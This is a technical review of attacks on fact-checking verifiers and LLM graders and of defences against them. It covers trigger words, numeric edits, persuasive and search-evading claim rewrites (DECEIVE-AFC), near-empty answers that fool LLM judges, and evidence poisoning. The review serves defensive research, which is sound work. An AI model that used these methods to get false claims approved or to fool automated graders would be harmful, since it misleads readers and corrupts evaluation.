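In most work on fact-checking, researchers use a simpler method: they generate a set of changed claims once, label them, and add them to the training data. This takes few resources, but the set stays the same while the verifier changes. If training stops "only" from misleading the verifier, another word becomes the one that misleads it most, and the set may not include that word.

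### What it would take for trigger words

For a verifier trained on FEVER, the full procedure would look like this:

1. Search for the strongest triggers for each of the six ways to change one verdict into another, as Atanasova and colleagues did.
2. Add each trigger to copies of claims with all three labels.
3. Give every edited claim the label it now deserves.
4. Train the verifier on these claims together with the original data.
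5. Search for triggers again on the new verifier, and repeat until the search finds nothing that does much damage.

The second step needs claims with all three labels because training could otherwise create a new shortcut. Suppose the trainer adds "investors" only to supported claims, since those are the ones the verifier got wrong when the word was added. Every claim that starts with "investors" in the new data is then labelled SUPPORTS. An attacker could use the word to get refuted claims approved, which hardly any trigger achieved on the original verifier.

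Relabelling matters most for words like "never" that can change a claim's correct label. A supported claim with "never" added usually needs the label REFUTES, since the old label would train the verifier to ignore the word. Adding "never" to a refuted claim often makes it true, so some of these edited claims need the label SUPPORTS. Once "never" appears with both labels, the verifier can't predict the label from the word alone and has to compare the claim with the evidence. Edits with no clear meaning, such as "None Philip D'Antoni produced Bullitt", are better left out of the training data.

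The last step is the best test of robustness, because a verifier can learn to ignore ten known words without getting better at comparing claims with evidence.

Single-word triggers have an advantage for the defender because the vocabulary has only about 50,000 words. FEVER has 145,449 training claims, so a trainer could put each word in front of about three claims in a single pass. Most of the words would be names, nouns and fragments that don't change the correct label, so people would mainly have to check the labels for a shorter list of words such as "only", "never" and "always". This might make the search for triggers unnecessary, but three examples per word may be too few to overcome a strong association the model has learned.

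### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

Arockiaraj and colleagues searched for three-word triggers that make a classifier label negative film reviews as positive. They then added triggers at random to the training reviews, retrained the classifier and searched again. They repeated this cycle 100 times, which took about two hours. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training data after the first round | Unchanged reviews | Reviews with a trigger |
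|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 82.5 | 3.0 |
| Original reviews, plus copies of 60% of them with triggers | 78.7 | 32.9 |
| Original reviews, plus copies of all of them with triggers | 78.0 | 32.9 |
| Only reviews with triggers | 83.9 | 48.8 |

The best version resisted triggers much better without losing accuracy on ordinary reviews, but a trigger still fooled it about half the time. Progress was also slow and uneven. In shorter trials of 20 rounds, accuracy under attack reached only 11% to 23%, depending on the settings. The model evidently had many triggers, and removing some left others for the next search to find.

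Even the 48.8% may overstate how well the defence works. The attacked reviews were apparently all negative, so a classifier could score better by labelling any review that opened with three odd words "negative". Accuracy on positive reviews with the same triggers would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report it. Single-word triggers also offer far fewer combinations than three-word ones, so the loop might finish sooner on a FEVER verifier. But a verifier has to stay sensitive to "never", whereas the film classifier could learn to ignore the start of a review.

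Repeated rounds of adversarial training can also make a verifier better on some kinds of claims and worse on others. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to identify the kind of error in a claim, such as a swapped name or an exaggerated number. They counted which kinds it missed most often, had another language model write new examples of those kinds, and retrained the verifier on them. After the last of four rounds, which used 7,787 training examples, macro F1 had risen by 14.9 points on HaluEval, a test of facts invented by language models, but had fallen by 12.4 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

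Yuan and colleagues conclude that each round specialises the verifier rather than improving it overall. They did not compare their targeted examples with the same number of random ones, so the shift may come from the extra data in general. The 1.5-point gain on FEVER is only about three more correct answers, because they used 200 claims. None of their examples were trigger words, but anyone who hardens a verifier in rounds should still test it after each round on data unrelated to the attack.

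### Correcting a verifier with 700 examples

In early work on FEVER, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) tried to repair already trained verifiers with about 700 symmetric pairs. The idea is the same as in adversarial training, since the pairs penalise models for using the shortcut that many triggers exploit. But the pairs were not chosen to fool a particular model, so this is not adversarial training in the strict sense.

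They compared two ways of using the pairs. One was to mix them into the FEVER training data from the start. The other was fine-tuning, which means taking a finished verifier and training it further on the pairs alone. Fine-tuning carries a risk known as catastrophic forgetting, in which the new examples overwrite what the model learned from the old ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits this by adding a penalty to the loss:

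total loss = loss on the new pairs + Σ (λ/2) × *F*ᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter *i* before fine-tuning and θᵢ is its current value. *F*ᵢ estimates how much the verifier's predictions on the original data depend on that parameter. Thorne and Vlachos calculated *F*ᵢ by squaring gradients on a sample of FEVER claims. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

Suppose λ is 10 and two parameters each move by 0.1. If *F* is 4 for the first, its penalty is 5 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.2. If *F* is 0.01 for the second, its penalty is only 0.0005. Training can therefore change the second parameter almost freely, but will move the first only if this substantially reduces the loss on the new pairs.

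The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Use of the 700 pairs | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric pairs | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| Mixed into the training data | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |

Plain fine-tuning on symmetric pairs raised BERT's score by 12 points on the symmetric test but lowered it by 8 on ordinary claims. Adding elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced the loss by 3.4 points and the gain by 2. Much of the loss on ordinary claims probably comes from those labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, because the symmetric pairs include none. Thorne and Vlachos saw an extreme case in natural language inference. When they fine-tuned a model without EWC on pairs of sentences with antonyms, all labelled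 as contradictions, it learned to call everything a contradiction.

For RoBERTa, mixing the pairs into the original training data looks like the better option, since it achieved about two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning without reducing performance on FEVER. EWC is more useful to someone who can't repeat the original training, because it needs only a sample of the original data. Anyone who trains a verifier on one kind of trigger will face the same choice, and including all three labels should reduce forgetting with either method.

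The test pairs were built the same way as the training pairs, so the gains show only that a verifier can learn to handle one kind of example from a few hundred cases. Other weaknesses may not respond as well. In a 2019 study by Nelson Liu and others, summarised by Arockiaraj and colleagues, a few corrective examples greatly improved how inference models handled negation and word overlap but hardly helped with spelling errors. Trigger words are more like negation than spelling errors, so a few examples may also help with them.

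### Redesigning the system instead

In *DeSePtion*, Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020) wrote 1,000 adversarial claims but used them only for testing. They trained their system on ordinary FEVER claims and tried to make it robust through its design. Their entry in the FEVER 2.0 competition was listed as CUNLP.

The new system picks its evidence one sentence at a time and predicts a verdict after each one. A separate set of rules handles dates. For a claim that the Latvian Soviet Socialist Republic belonged to the Soviet Union "3 years after 2009", the rules calculate 2012, compare it with 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved, and return REFUTES. The table compares the new system's accuracy, in per cent, with that of the team's earlier design.

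| Kind of claim | Earlier design | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts joined by "and" | 17.0 | 40.7 |
| A detail that the evidence doesn't cover | 48.0 | 80.0 |
| A date expressed differently | 31.0 | 53.5 |
| A name shared by several people or things | 70.8 | 79.2 |
| Facts from more than one page | 55.8 | 33.7 |
| Events on different pages to put in order | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Words replaced by close alternatives | 33.3 | 29.8 |

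On the full FEVER 2.0 test, which requires both the verdict and the evidence to be right, the score rose from 32.9% to 36.6%. The date rules helped with dates, and the step-by-step verdicts probably helped with added details. But accuracy did not improve on the last row, which is the closest to trigger words. Its claims came from a search for replacement words that would mislead a BERT verifier. The new system found the right evidence for these claims more often (75.7%, up from 65.7%) but still misjudged most of them.

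Liu and colleagues' survey lists this system as a defence against all seven kinds of claim, although it was more accurate on only four. Its developers, Hidey and colleagues, warn that a system built in separate stages may need a new repair for each new attack.

### Six ways to change a number

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) reports the most thorough recent experiment. It used QuanTemp, a dataset of real-world claims containing numbers, reduced to the labels True and False. Every model received gold evidence, so mistakes in finding evidence did not affect the results. Software then changed the numbers in six ways.

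| Change | Version that keeps the value | Version that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Numeration | 3.5% → three point five percent | 3.5% → thirty-five percent |
| Approximation | 50 years → about 50 years | 50 years → about 5 years |
| Range | 30 million → 25–35 million | 30 million → 10–15 million |
| Random | none | 12 points → 47 points |
| Negation | none | 5% → −5% |
| Masking | none | 3.5% → #### |

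A true claim stays True in the middle column and becomes False in the right-hand column. False claims keep their label in both. Aarnes and Setty then fine-tuned models from Qwen3, a family of open language models, on equal numbers of original and changed claims. They froze the original parameters and trained a small set of added ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on true claims that a change had made false.

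| Change | 8B model, no fine-tuning | 8B, original claims only | 8B, all six changes | GPT-5.4 Pro, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | 69.6 | 7.4 | 96.3 | 86.1 |
| Approximation | 85.1 | 8.6 | 95.7 | 92.7 |
| Range | 82.4 | 9.5 | 95.8 | 93.4 |
| Random | 87.0 | 12.5 | 99.5 | 90.1 |
| Negation | 27.3 | 7.7 | 98.1 | 39.2 |
| Masking | 8.9 | 5.6 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| Overall | 62.8 | 8.7 | 97.7 | 74.0 |

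Ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst result. Training on the original claims raised accuracy on unchanged true claims from 86% to 96%, but the model then accepted more than 90% of the claims that had been altered to make them false. It also gave the right verdict on about 96% of true claims with harmless edits. A model that ignored the numbers and repeated its verdict on the original claim would get almost the same scores. Each original claim has its own evidence and one fixed label, so nothing in the training data penalised ignoring the numbers.

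Adding the changed claims to the training data removed it. Smaller models benefited too, with 97.6% for the 4B model and about 88% for the two smallest (0.6B and 1.7B). The paper's abstract gives a slightly higher figure, 98.7%, for an 8B version trained only on changed claims.

Masking exaggerates the fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-5.4 Pro. A claim that unemployment fell to "####" doesn't state anything false, and most people would say it can't be checked. The test has no label for uncheckable claims and counts True as an error. GPT-5.4 Pro was given no information about this convention, while the fine-tuned model was trained on hundreds of examples of it. By a rough calculation, leaving out the masked claims raises GPT-5.4 Pro to about 87%, compared with 97% for the fine-tuned 8B model. The fine-tuned model is still clearly ahead, but by about 10 points instead of 24.

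### Changes that the training left out

Aarnes and Setty also trained the 8B model on five of the six kinds of change and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on true claims made false stayed between 94% and 98% when the omitted kind was approximation, range or random changes, but was 67.3% for negation, 62.0% for numeration and 13.4% for masking. They read this as evidence that much of the robustness extends to unseen changes.

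Results were worse on the harmless edits. The model trained without approximations rejected 98% of claims with a wrong "about" figure, but it accepted only 54% of those where "about" left a true claim true. It had partly learned to answer False when a number looked unfamiliar. Three kinds of change have equal numbers of harmless and label-flipping edits to true claims, so averaging accuracy across both gives a fairer measure.

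| Change | No fine-tuning | Trained on the other five | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 82.8 | 75.9 | 92.4 |
| Range | 83.8 | 80.5 | 94.5 |
| Numeration | 78.5 | 77.5 | 93.8 |

On this measure, training on the other five kinds of change brought no visible benefit on the sixth. The untuned model's scores are somewhat too high because they exclude the 10% to 18% of answers that the scoring software couldn't read. If those were counted as errors, the untuned model would fall behind the one trained on the other five kinds. Even so, most of the improvement appears only when the training data include the kind of change being tested.

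Training on a single kind of change gave more extreme results. A model trained only on random replacements caught 81% of all label-flipping changes but accepted just 18% of the harmless ranges.

Aarnes and Setty also argue from the size of the gains that the model learned to compare quantities. Training on all six kinds raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the new number was within 10% of the old one, and by 2.9 points when it differed by more than 100%. In their view, a model that merely spotted signs of editing should gain most from the most conspicuous edits. But the untuned model already got 96.7% of the conspicuous cases right, so it had little room to improve, and training removed a larger share of the errors on conspicuous edits (88%) than on close ones (62%). The pattern of gains therefore doesn't prove that the model compares numbers, though its 95.5% accuracy on the close cases after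 training suggests that it does to some extent.

The robustness carried over to Spanish. On Spanish claims with the same kinds of change, the model trained in English was 97.1% accurate on true claims made false. The untuned model was 73.7% accurate on the quarter of cases where it gave a readable answer. On AVeriTeC, which contains claims from fact-checking websites, the two models were about equally accurate where both gave a readable verdict.

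### When the evidence changes instead of the claim

The hardened model did badly when the number changed in the evidence. Aarnes and Setty tested this on 11,887 examples from VitaminC in which a Wikipedia edit changed a number. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the middle column, a pair counts as correct only if the model judged the claim correctly against both the old and the new sentence.

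| Training data for the 8B model | VitaminC, single examples | VitaminC, pairs | QuanTemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 84.3 | not given |
| QuanTemp with all six changes | 78.4 | 54.5 | 97.5 |
| VitaminC | 98.1 | 96.6 | 80.9 |
| Both | 98.3 | 97.2 | 98.2 |

Adversarial training on one dataset made the model clearly worse on the other. For example, it labelled the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million" as supported by earnings of $24.9 million. It had learned to check whether two numbers were close, which was enough for the six changes but not for claims with "more than" or "less than". Explaining this mistake in the prompt recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. The untuned model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before it answers, while the fine-tuned one gives only a verdict, so the extra reasoning may explain part of the difference.

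Joint training solved the problem. The model trained on both datasets did slightly better on each than the model trained only on that dataset. A defender who knows about two weaknesses can therefore fix both, apparently without a trade-off.

Aarnes and Setty trained each version only once. A difference of 80 points is too large to be due to chance, but a difference of about one point, such as the advantage of joint training over the specialists, could be. Their statistical tests account for the choice of test examples but not for variation between training runs. All the fine-tuned models also belong to one family.

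The changes concern numbers, and software made them in advance, without searching for ones that fool the trained model. The 97.7% is therefore an average over those edits, and an attacker who can try several would do better. If each edit had an independent 2.3% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tried 20 on the same claim would have a 37% chance of at least one success. A search for trigger words is more selective still, because it tries the whole vocabulary and keeps whatever works. If a verifier treats some word the way the model trained without masking examples treated "####", the search is likely to find it.

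## Are fact checkers built on large language models still swayed by wording?

Large language models can check claims without training on FEVER, so they need not learn its give-away phrases, but they still react to wording. Llama 3 8B, used without such training, lost 12 points of accuracy when another model rewrote claims in the style of propaganda. GPT-4o-search-preview, which searches the web, fell from 90.5% to 57.4% on claims rewritten to mislead it. Misreading explains only part of these drops, because some rewrites changed what the claim said and others probably led the search to worse evidence. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, so the figures don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

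### What has changed since 2020

The verifier in the 2020 trigger-word attack was a RoBERTa model trained on FEVER's labelled claims. A large language model can do the same job from a prompt that contains an instruction, the claim, the evidence and the allowed verdicts, sometimes with a few worked examples. The model outputs a label, and in many systems it first writes out its reasoning or searches the web for evidence.

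A model trained on FEVER can learn that "did not" usually goes with REFUTES in that dataset and that SUPPORTS is its most common label. Skipping that training removes the best-documented cause of the problem, unless the model's pretraining text included FEVER, which has been public since 2018. Some teams still train language models on the dataset.

Other causes may remain, since a model could associate negative words with falsehood in general, treat shared wording as a sign of support, or answer from memory instead of from the evidence. Leite and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct the true and false claims from FEVER, with no evidence and no FEVER training, and it classified 75.3% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It must have used remembered facts, hints in the wording, or both. Web search adds another weak point, because the claim's wording influences what the system searches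 for.

The tests on these models change claims in many ways, from typos to complete rewrites, but they don't search for one word that misleads the model on every claim. They therefore measure sensitivity to wording in general and give only indirect evidence about trigger words.

### Misspellings and an empty phrase

In *FactEval*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) applied 16 kinds of edit to FEVER claims, counting contractions and expansions as one kind. The edits included typos, synonyms, shuffled words and digits in place of letters. They tested the edited claims on BERT, which they had trained on FEVER, and on three small language models they had not trained on it (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B). They kept the evidence the same throughout, so any new errors came from the models' verdicts rather than from the search for evidence.

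The edit most like a trigger word adds "and true is true" three times to the end of every claim. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three labels. The last column compares the "and true is true" edit with a much milder one, which shortens phrases such as "did not" to "didn't".

| Model and prompt | Unchanged | Contractions | Added phrase | Phrase minus contractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on FEVER | 94.0 | 81.4 | 80.3 | −1.1 |
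| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 57.4 | 47.6 | 44.7 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, six examples | 66.6 | 63.3 | 41.2 | −22.1 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 72.7 | 70.3 | 66.5 | −3.8 |
| Mistral 7B, six examples | 83.8 | 81.9 | 77.5 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B, step-by-step reasoning | 81.1 | 76.0 | 76.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 7B, no examples | 77.4 | 75.7 | 74.1 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 7B, six examples | 61.3 | 49.5 | 56.7 | +7.1 |
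| Gemma 7B, step-by-step reasoning | 72.1 | 66.4 | 65.8 | −0.6 |

BERT's score fell nearly 14 points with the added phrase and almost as much with contractions, which should leave most claims unchanged. The reverse edit, from "didn't" to "did not", left it at 81.8%, and writing numbers as words left it at 81.6%. These three edits each affect a small and different group of claims, so they shouldn't all lower the score by 12 or 13 points. Something else must differ between the original and altered test sets. In the published examples, some altered claims have also lost their capital letters or gained spaces around punctuation, which may be part of the reason.

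Compared with contractions, the phrase did serious harm only to Llama 3 8B with six examples in the prompt. This was a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and Mamta and Cocarascu suggest that the phrase confused it about the pattern in the examples. The survey by Liu and colleagues therefore probably overrates the phrase by ranking it among the most disruptive edits.

Replacing letters with similar-looking digits reduced accuracy far more. At the heavier of two settings, every model's accuracy fell to between 37% and 51%, compared with 33% for guessing. A patient reader can still work out what such a claim says, so the correct verdict hasn't changed. When the replacements are look-alike letters, the usual error is fairly mild, because in most of the published examples the model switches to NOT ENOUGH INFO.

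Other edits did change the claim. Replacing adjectives with synonyms turned the film *A Good Day to Die Hard* into "A nice Day to Die Hard". Shuffling the words can reverse who did what to whom. Swapping neighbouring characters turned 1997 into 1979 in a claim about when *No Way Out* came out, and Llama and Gemma changed their verdict from SUPPORTS to REFUTES. The new verdict may well be right, but the test counts it as an error. Newer models can also ignore an edit that matters. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected only 39% of the claims that were true until a minus sign made them false.

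Asking for step-by-step reasoning was an unreliable defence. It raised Mistral's accuracy on unchanged claims from 72.7% to 81.1%, but lowered it from 46.6% to 42.7% on claims with the heavier digit replacement. It lowered Gemma's accuracy on both types of claim.

Mamta and Cocarascu tested two other defences. Adding edited claims to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on claims with heavy digit replacement from 48.7% to 77.1%, and it still scored 93.0% on unchanged claims. This training did not help with swapped characters, where accuracy stayed at about 72%.

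For Mistral, they put six altered claims and their originals into the prompt instead. This raised accuracy from 43.0% to 51.1% on claims with heavy digit replacement but lowered it from 77.5% to 74.6% on claims with "and true is true". The prompt with that phrase also lowered accuracy on unchanged claims, from 83.8% to 77.4%, so it seems to have made Mistral worse at the task in general rather than more sensitive to the phrase.

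### Claims rewritten to persuade

The persuasion study by Leite and colleagues is a better test of whether training on FEVER causes the problem, because it compares the same model with and without that training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the new claims using the 15 techniques that had passed the hand check, including vague language and repetition. Llama 3 8B Instruct then judged the claims with gold evidence. The table shows Llama's accuracy in per cent.

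| Claims | Training on the dataset | Original claims | Average over the techniques | Worst technique for each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | yes | 90.3 | 76.1 | 12.7 |
| FEVER | no | 89.3 | 77.1 | 15.3 |
| FEVEROUS | yes | 85.0 | 76.5 | 35.4 |
| FEVEROUS | no | 78.2 | 69.1 | 14.6 |

On FEVER, the model was about equally vulnerable with and without the training, so the dataset's giveaway phrases can't be the main reason for these errors. Simpler edits such as typos, synonyms and plain paraphrases left the untrained model at 81% to 86%, so persuasive language did more harm than ordinary rewording.

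The size of this difference is uncertain, because the original label no longer applied to 9.8% of the hand-checked rewrites. If the untrained model failed on all of these, they would account for up to 9 of the 12 points it lost on FEVER. The last column is even less reliable, because the worst rewrites are probably much more likely to have changed the label.

One of the published successful attacks depends on a labelling mistake in FEVER. The dataset marks as false the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, although the gold evidence describes it that way. A verifier classified the original claim as false and a rewrite addressed to "true fans" as true. The study counts this as a successful attack, even though the rewrite corrected the verifier's answer.

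As with trigger words, the errors were mostly true claims being judged false. Leite and colleagues broke the errors down for a RoBERTa verifier given gold evidence. Among FEVER claims the verifier had judged correctly, a rewrite changed the verdict to "false" for an average of 39.2% of the true claims, but to "true" for only 7.0% of the false ones.

Vague language was the main exception. It led RoBERTa to accept 38% of the false FEVER claims it had previously rejected, and 15% of those in FEVEROUS. In one case, a claim that a plover's eggs take 50 days to incubate became a claim that they take "approximately one and a half months". The verifier accepted the new claim, which is still false because the evidence gives about 30 days. Repeating part of the claim was the next most effective technique, at 25% on FEVER and 10% on FEVEROUS.

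The study also measured the search separately, using the share of the right Wikipedia pages that appeared in the first five results. The table shows how many percentage points that share fell on FEVER for BM25, which matches words, and Contriever, which compares meanings.

| Rewrite | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 15 techniques | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| Vague language | 52.8 | 42.0 |
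| Repetition | 8.7 | 2.1 |

Vague language therefore causes errors in both the search and the verdict. The rewritten plover claim, for example, no longer names the bird, so a search engine has little information to work with. Repetition hardly affects the search, so most of the errors it causes must occur in the verdict.

Leite and colleagues propose giving verifiers richer and better-structured evidence. In support, they note that vague language misleads verifiers less often on FEVEROUS, which supplies more evidence per claim than FEVER, including tables. But FEVEROUS claims are also about three times as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence. They did not test a defence, and they warn that training on persuasive rewrites might not restore accuracy.

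### Does the rewrite still make the same claim?

When a language model rewrites claims freely, more than half of the rewrites may be invalid. In *AtomEval* (Cen, 2026), annotators compared 420 machine-written rewrites with the original FEVER claims and judged 217 (52%) invalid. In one example, the original claim gives 2010 as the year of the film *Reign Over Me*, and the evidence gives 2007. Mistral 7B's rewrite mentioned 2007 and added a rumour about 2005. A verifier that accepts the date in such a rewrite has not accepted the original false claim.

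This standard is stricter than the persuasion study's. Cen required a rewrite to make the same false statement, whereas Leite and colleagues checked only whether the correct label stayed the same, so the two rates of invalid rewrites, 52% and 9.8%, are not directly comparable.

Cen then built software that splits each claim into small facts and checks whether the rewrite preserves them. The target was a Llama 3 8B verifier trained on FEVER, and all the original claims were false. Mistral 7B's rewrites in the most successful style misled the verifier 55.8% of the time, but only 33.5% after the software had removed invalid rewrites. For GPT-4's rewrites in the same style, the rate fell from 8.2% to 6.3%.

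GPT-4, the more capable writer, was thus a much weaker attacker. One likely reason is that it kept the falsehood intact, as instructed, so the evidence contradicted the claim as clearly as before. The corrected rates are approximate, because when the software reported that a rewrite had distorted the core facts, the annotators agreed about 77% of the time. Still, some valid rewrites misled the verifier, so changes of meaning don't explain all the successful attacks.

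### Systems that search the web

Ou and colleagues tested fact-checking systems that find their own evidence. In DECEIVE-AFC, GPT-4o rewrites a claim so that it is harder to search for, harder to follow, or dependent on several facts. A search-enabled model, GPT-4o-search-preview, judges the rewritten claim, and GPT-4o revises it for up to ten rounds. The test used 1,642 real-world claims labelled true or false, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

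The researchers then gave the finished claims to three other systems, HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME. The paper doesn't name the language models these systems use. The last column shows the most damaging of four spelling edits from FactEval.

| System | Original claims | Rewritten claims | Worst spelling edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-search-preview | 90.5 | 57.4 | not given |
| HiSS | 77.5 | 61.9 | 69.1 |
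| LEMMA | 66.1 | 51.1 | 55.2 |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 53.7 | 70.6 |

The attack also worked on systems that GPT-4o had not targeted, which suggests that the systems share some weaknesses. The spelling edits were less effective. HiSS refused to judge many of the claims with digits in place of letters, so the table leaves out its results for those claims.

When the team checked meaning during the revisions, the share of all claims that counted as valid successes rose from 23.1% to 36.6%, while the share that changed verdict fell only slightly, from 43.3% to 42.1%. A few of the permitted changes are still debatable. Rewording a claim in conditional or speculative language, for example, can make it assert less, and NOT ENOUGH INFO would then sometimes be a fair answer.

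The errors also did not all go in one direction. According to the published precision and recall, GPT-4o-search-preview put fewer claims into the "positive" class after the attack, while LEMMA put about 78% of all claims there. If "positive" means true, as seems likely, LEMMA accepted about three quarters of the false claims. That would be a far more useful result for someone spreading falsehoods than trigger words achieved on FEVER. (The paper codes true claims as 0 in its definitions, which could mean the opposite.)

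It is hard to tell whether these errors began in the search or in the verdict, because Ou and colleagues let each system search again after changing the claim, which could affect both. They also note that GPT-4o-search-preview can often find a published fact-check that contains the original claim and its verdict. Some of the 90.5% may therefore come from looking up the answer. A rewritten claim that no longer matches the published fact-check would remove this advantage, even if the model read all its evidence correctly. Giving the model the same evidence for both versions of each claim would separate search errors from verdict errors.

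Evidence retrieval is a weak point even without an attack. Usmanova and colleagues found that replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across models. On ClimateCheck, BM25 put only 6.5% of the relevant abstracts among its first five results, and Llama 3.1 70B did better with no evidence than with retrieved abstracts. A verifier tested with gold evidence may therefore perform much worse in a live system, even if it resists trigger words.

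Ou and colleagues proposed two defences but tested neither. The first is to fine-tune the language model on pairs of original and rewritten claims, so that it learns to recognise the same fact in different words. This resembles adversarial training and may also be weak against changes missing from the training data. The second is to check the intermediate steps. A system could confirm that it has understood the claim, correct a poor search query, and reject unreliable sources before reaching a verdict. This would address search errors, which fine-tuning the verifier alone may not.

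### Teaching a grader to reject empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that language models that grade answers against a reference solution sometimes approve an answer with almost no content. Grading differs from claim verification, but both require a model to compare two texts and return a verdict. The researchers reduced the problem with simple data augmentation.

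The researchers started with 160,000 graded answers to questions from many subjects. For a random 20,000 of these, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step answer and kept only its first sentence. They labelled all 20,000 sentences "incorrect" because such openings usually introduce a solution without solving anything. They made sure that none matched the ten phrases and symbols in the test, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined data.

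| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average false approvals | Highest rate for any phrase and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No training as a grader | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 opening sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the average improvement came from ordinary training as a grader. The added examples mattered more for the worst case, which an attacker would care about most. They did not make the grader too strict, since its agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without them.

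The ten test phrases were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show how often the grader would be misled by phrases from a new search targeting its remaining weaknesses. Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote was again unreliable. It lowered the average false-approval rate of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the untrained 7B model's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Only part of the method could be used for fact-checking. Zhao and colleagues could safely give every added example the same label because an opening sentence on its own never answers the question. A claim with an extra word might be supported, refuted or undecided, so giving all such claims one label would teach the model a new false link between the word and that label.

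### When the evidence is contaminated

Resistance to wording doesn't protect a verifier from false evidence. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) kept the claims unchanged and used Gemma 3 12B to write misleading passages about them. They added five passages for each training claim to the evidence collection, then trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a much smaller model than the language models above, as the verifier on the evidence the search then returned.

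On LIAR-RAW, a dataset with six labels from "pants on fire" to "true", the planted passages made up 7.4% of the collection. With the larger of two search models, the verifier's F1 fell from 0.266 to 0.133, averaged over five runs. The test evidence was clean, so the drop came from what the verifier had learned from the planted passages during training. Qazi and colleagues did not test a verifier known to be robust to wording, but that robustness would not have helped because no claim had been changed.

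Their defence, GLAD, filters the 20 passages that the search returns by discarding the 10 that least resemble the others in meaning and vocabulary. This raised F1 to 0.239, recovering about 80% of the loss. On clean evidence, it changed F1 by no more than 0.012 in any of four tests. The model that wrote the planted passages was given no information about the filter. An attacker who knew about it could write passages that share more vocabulary with the genuine evidence.
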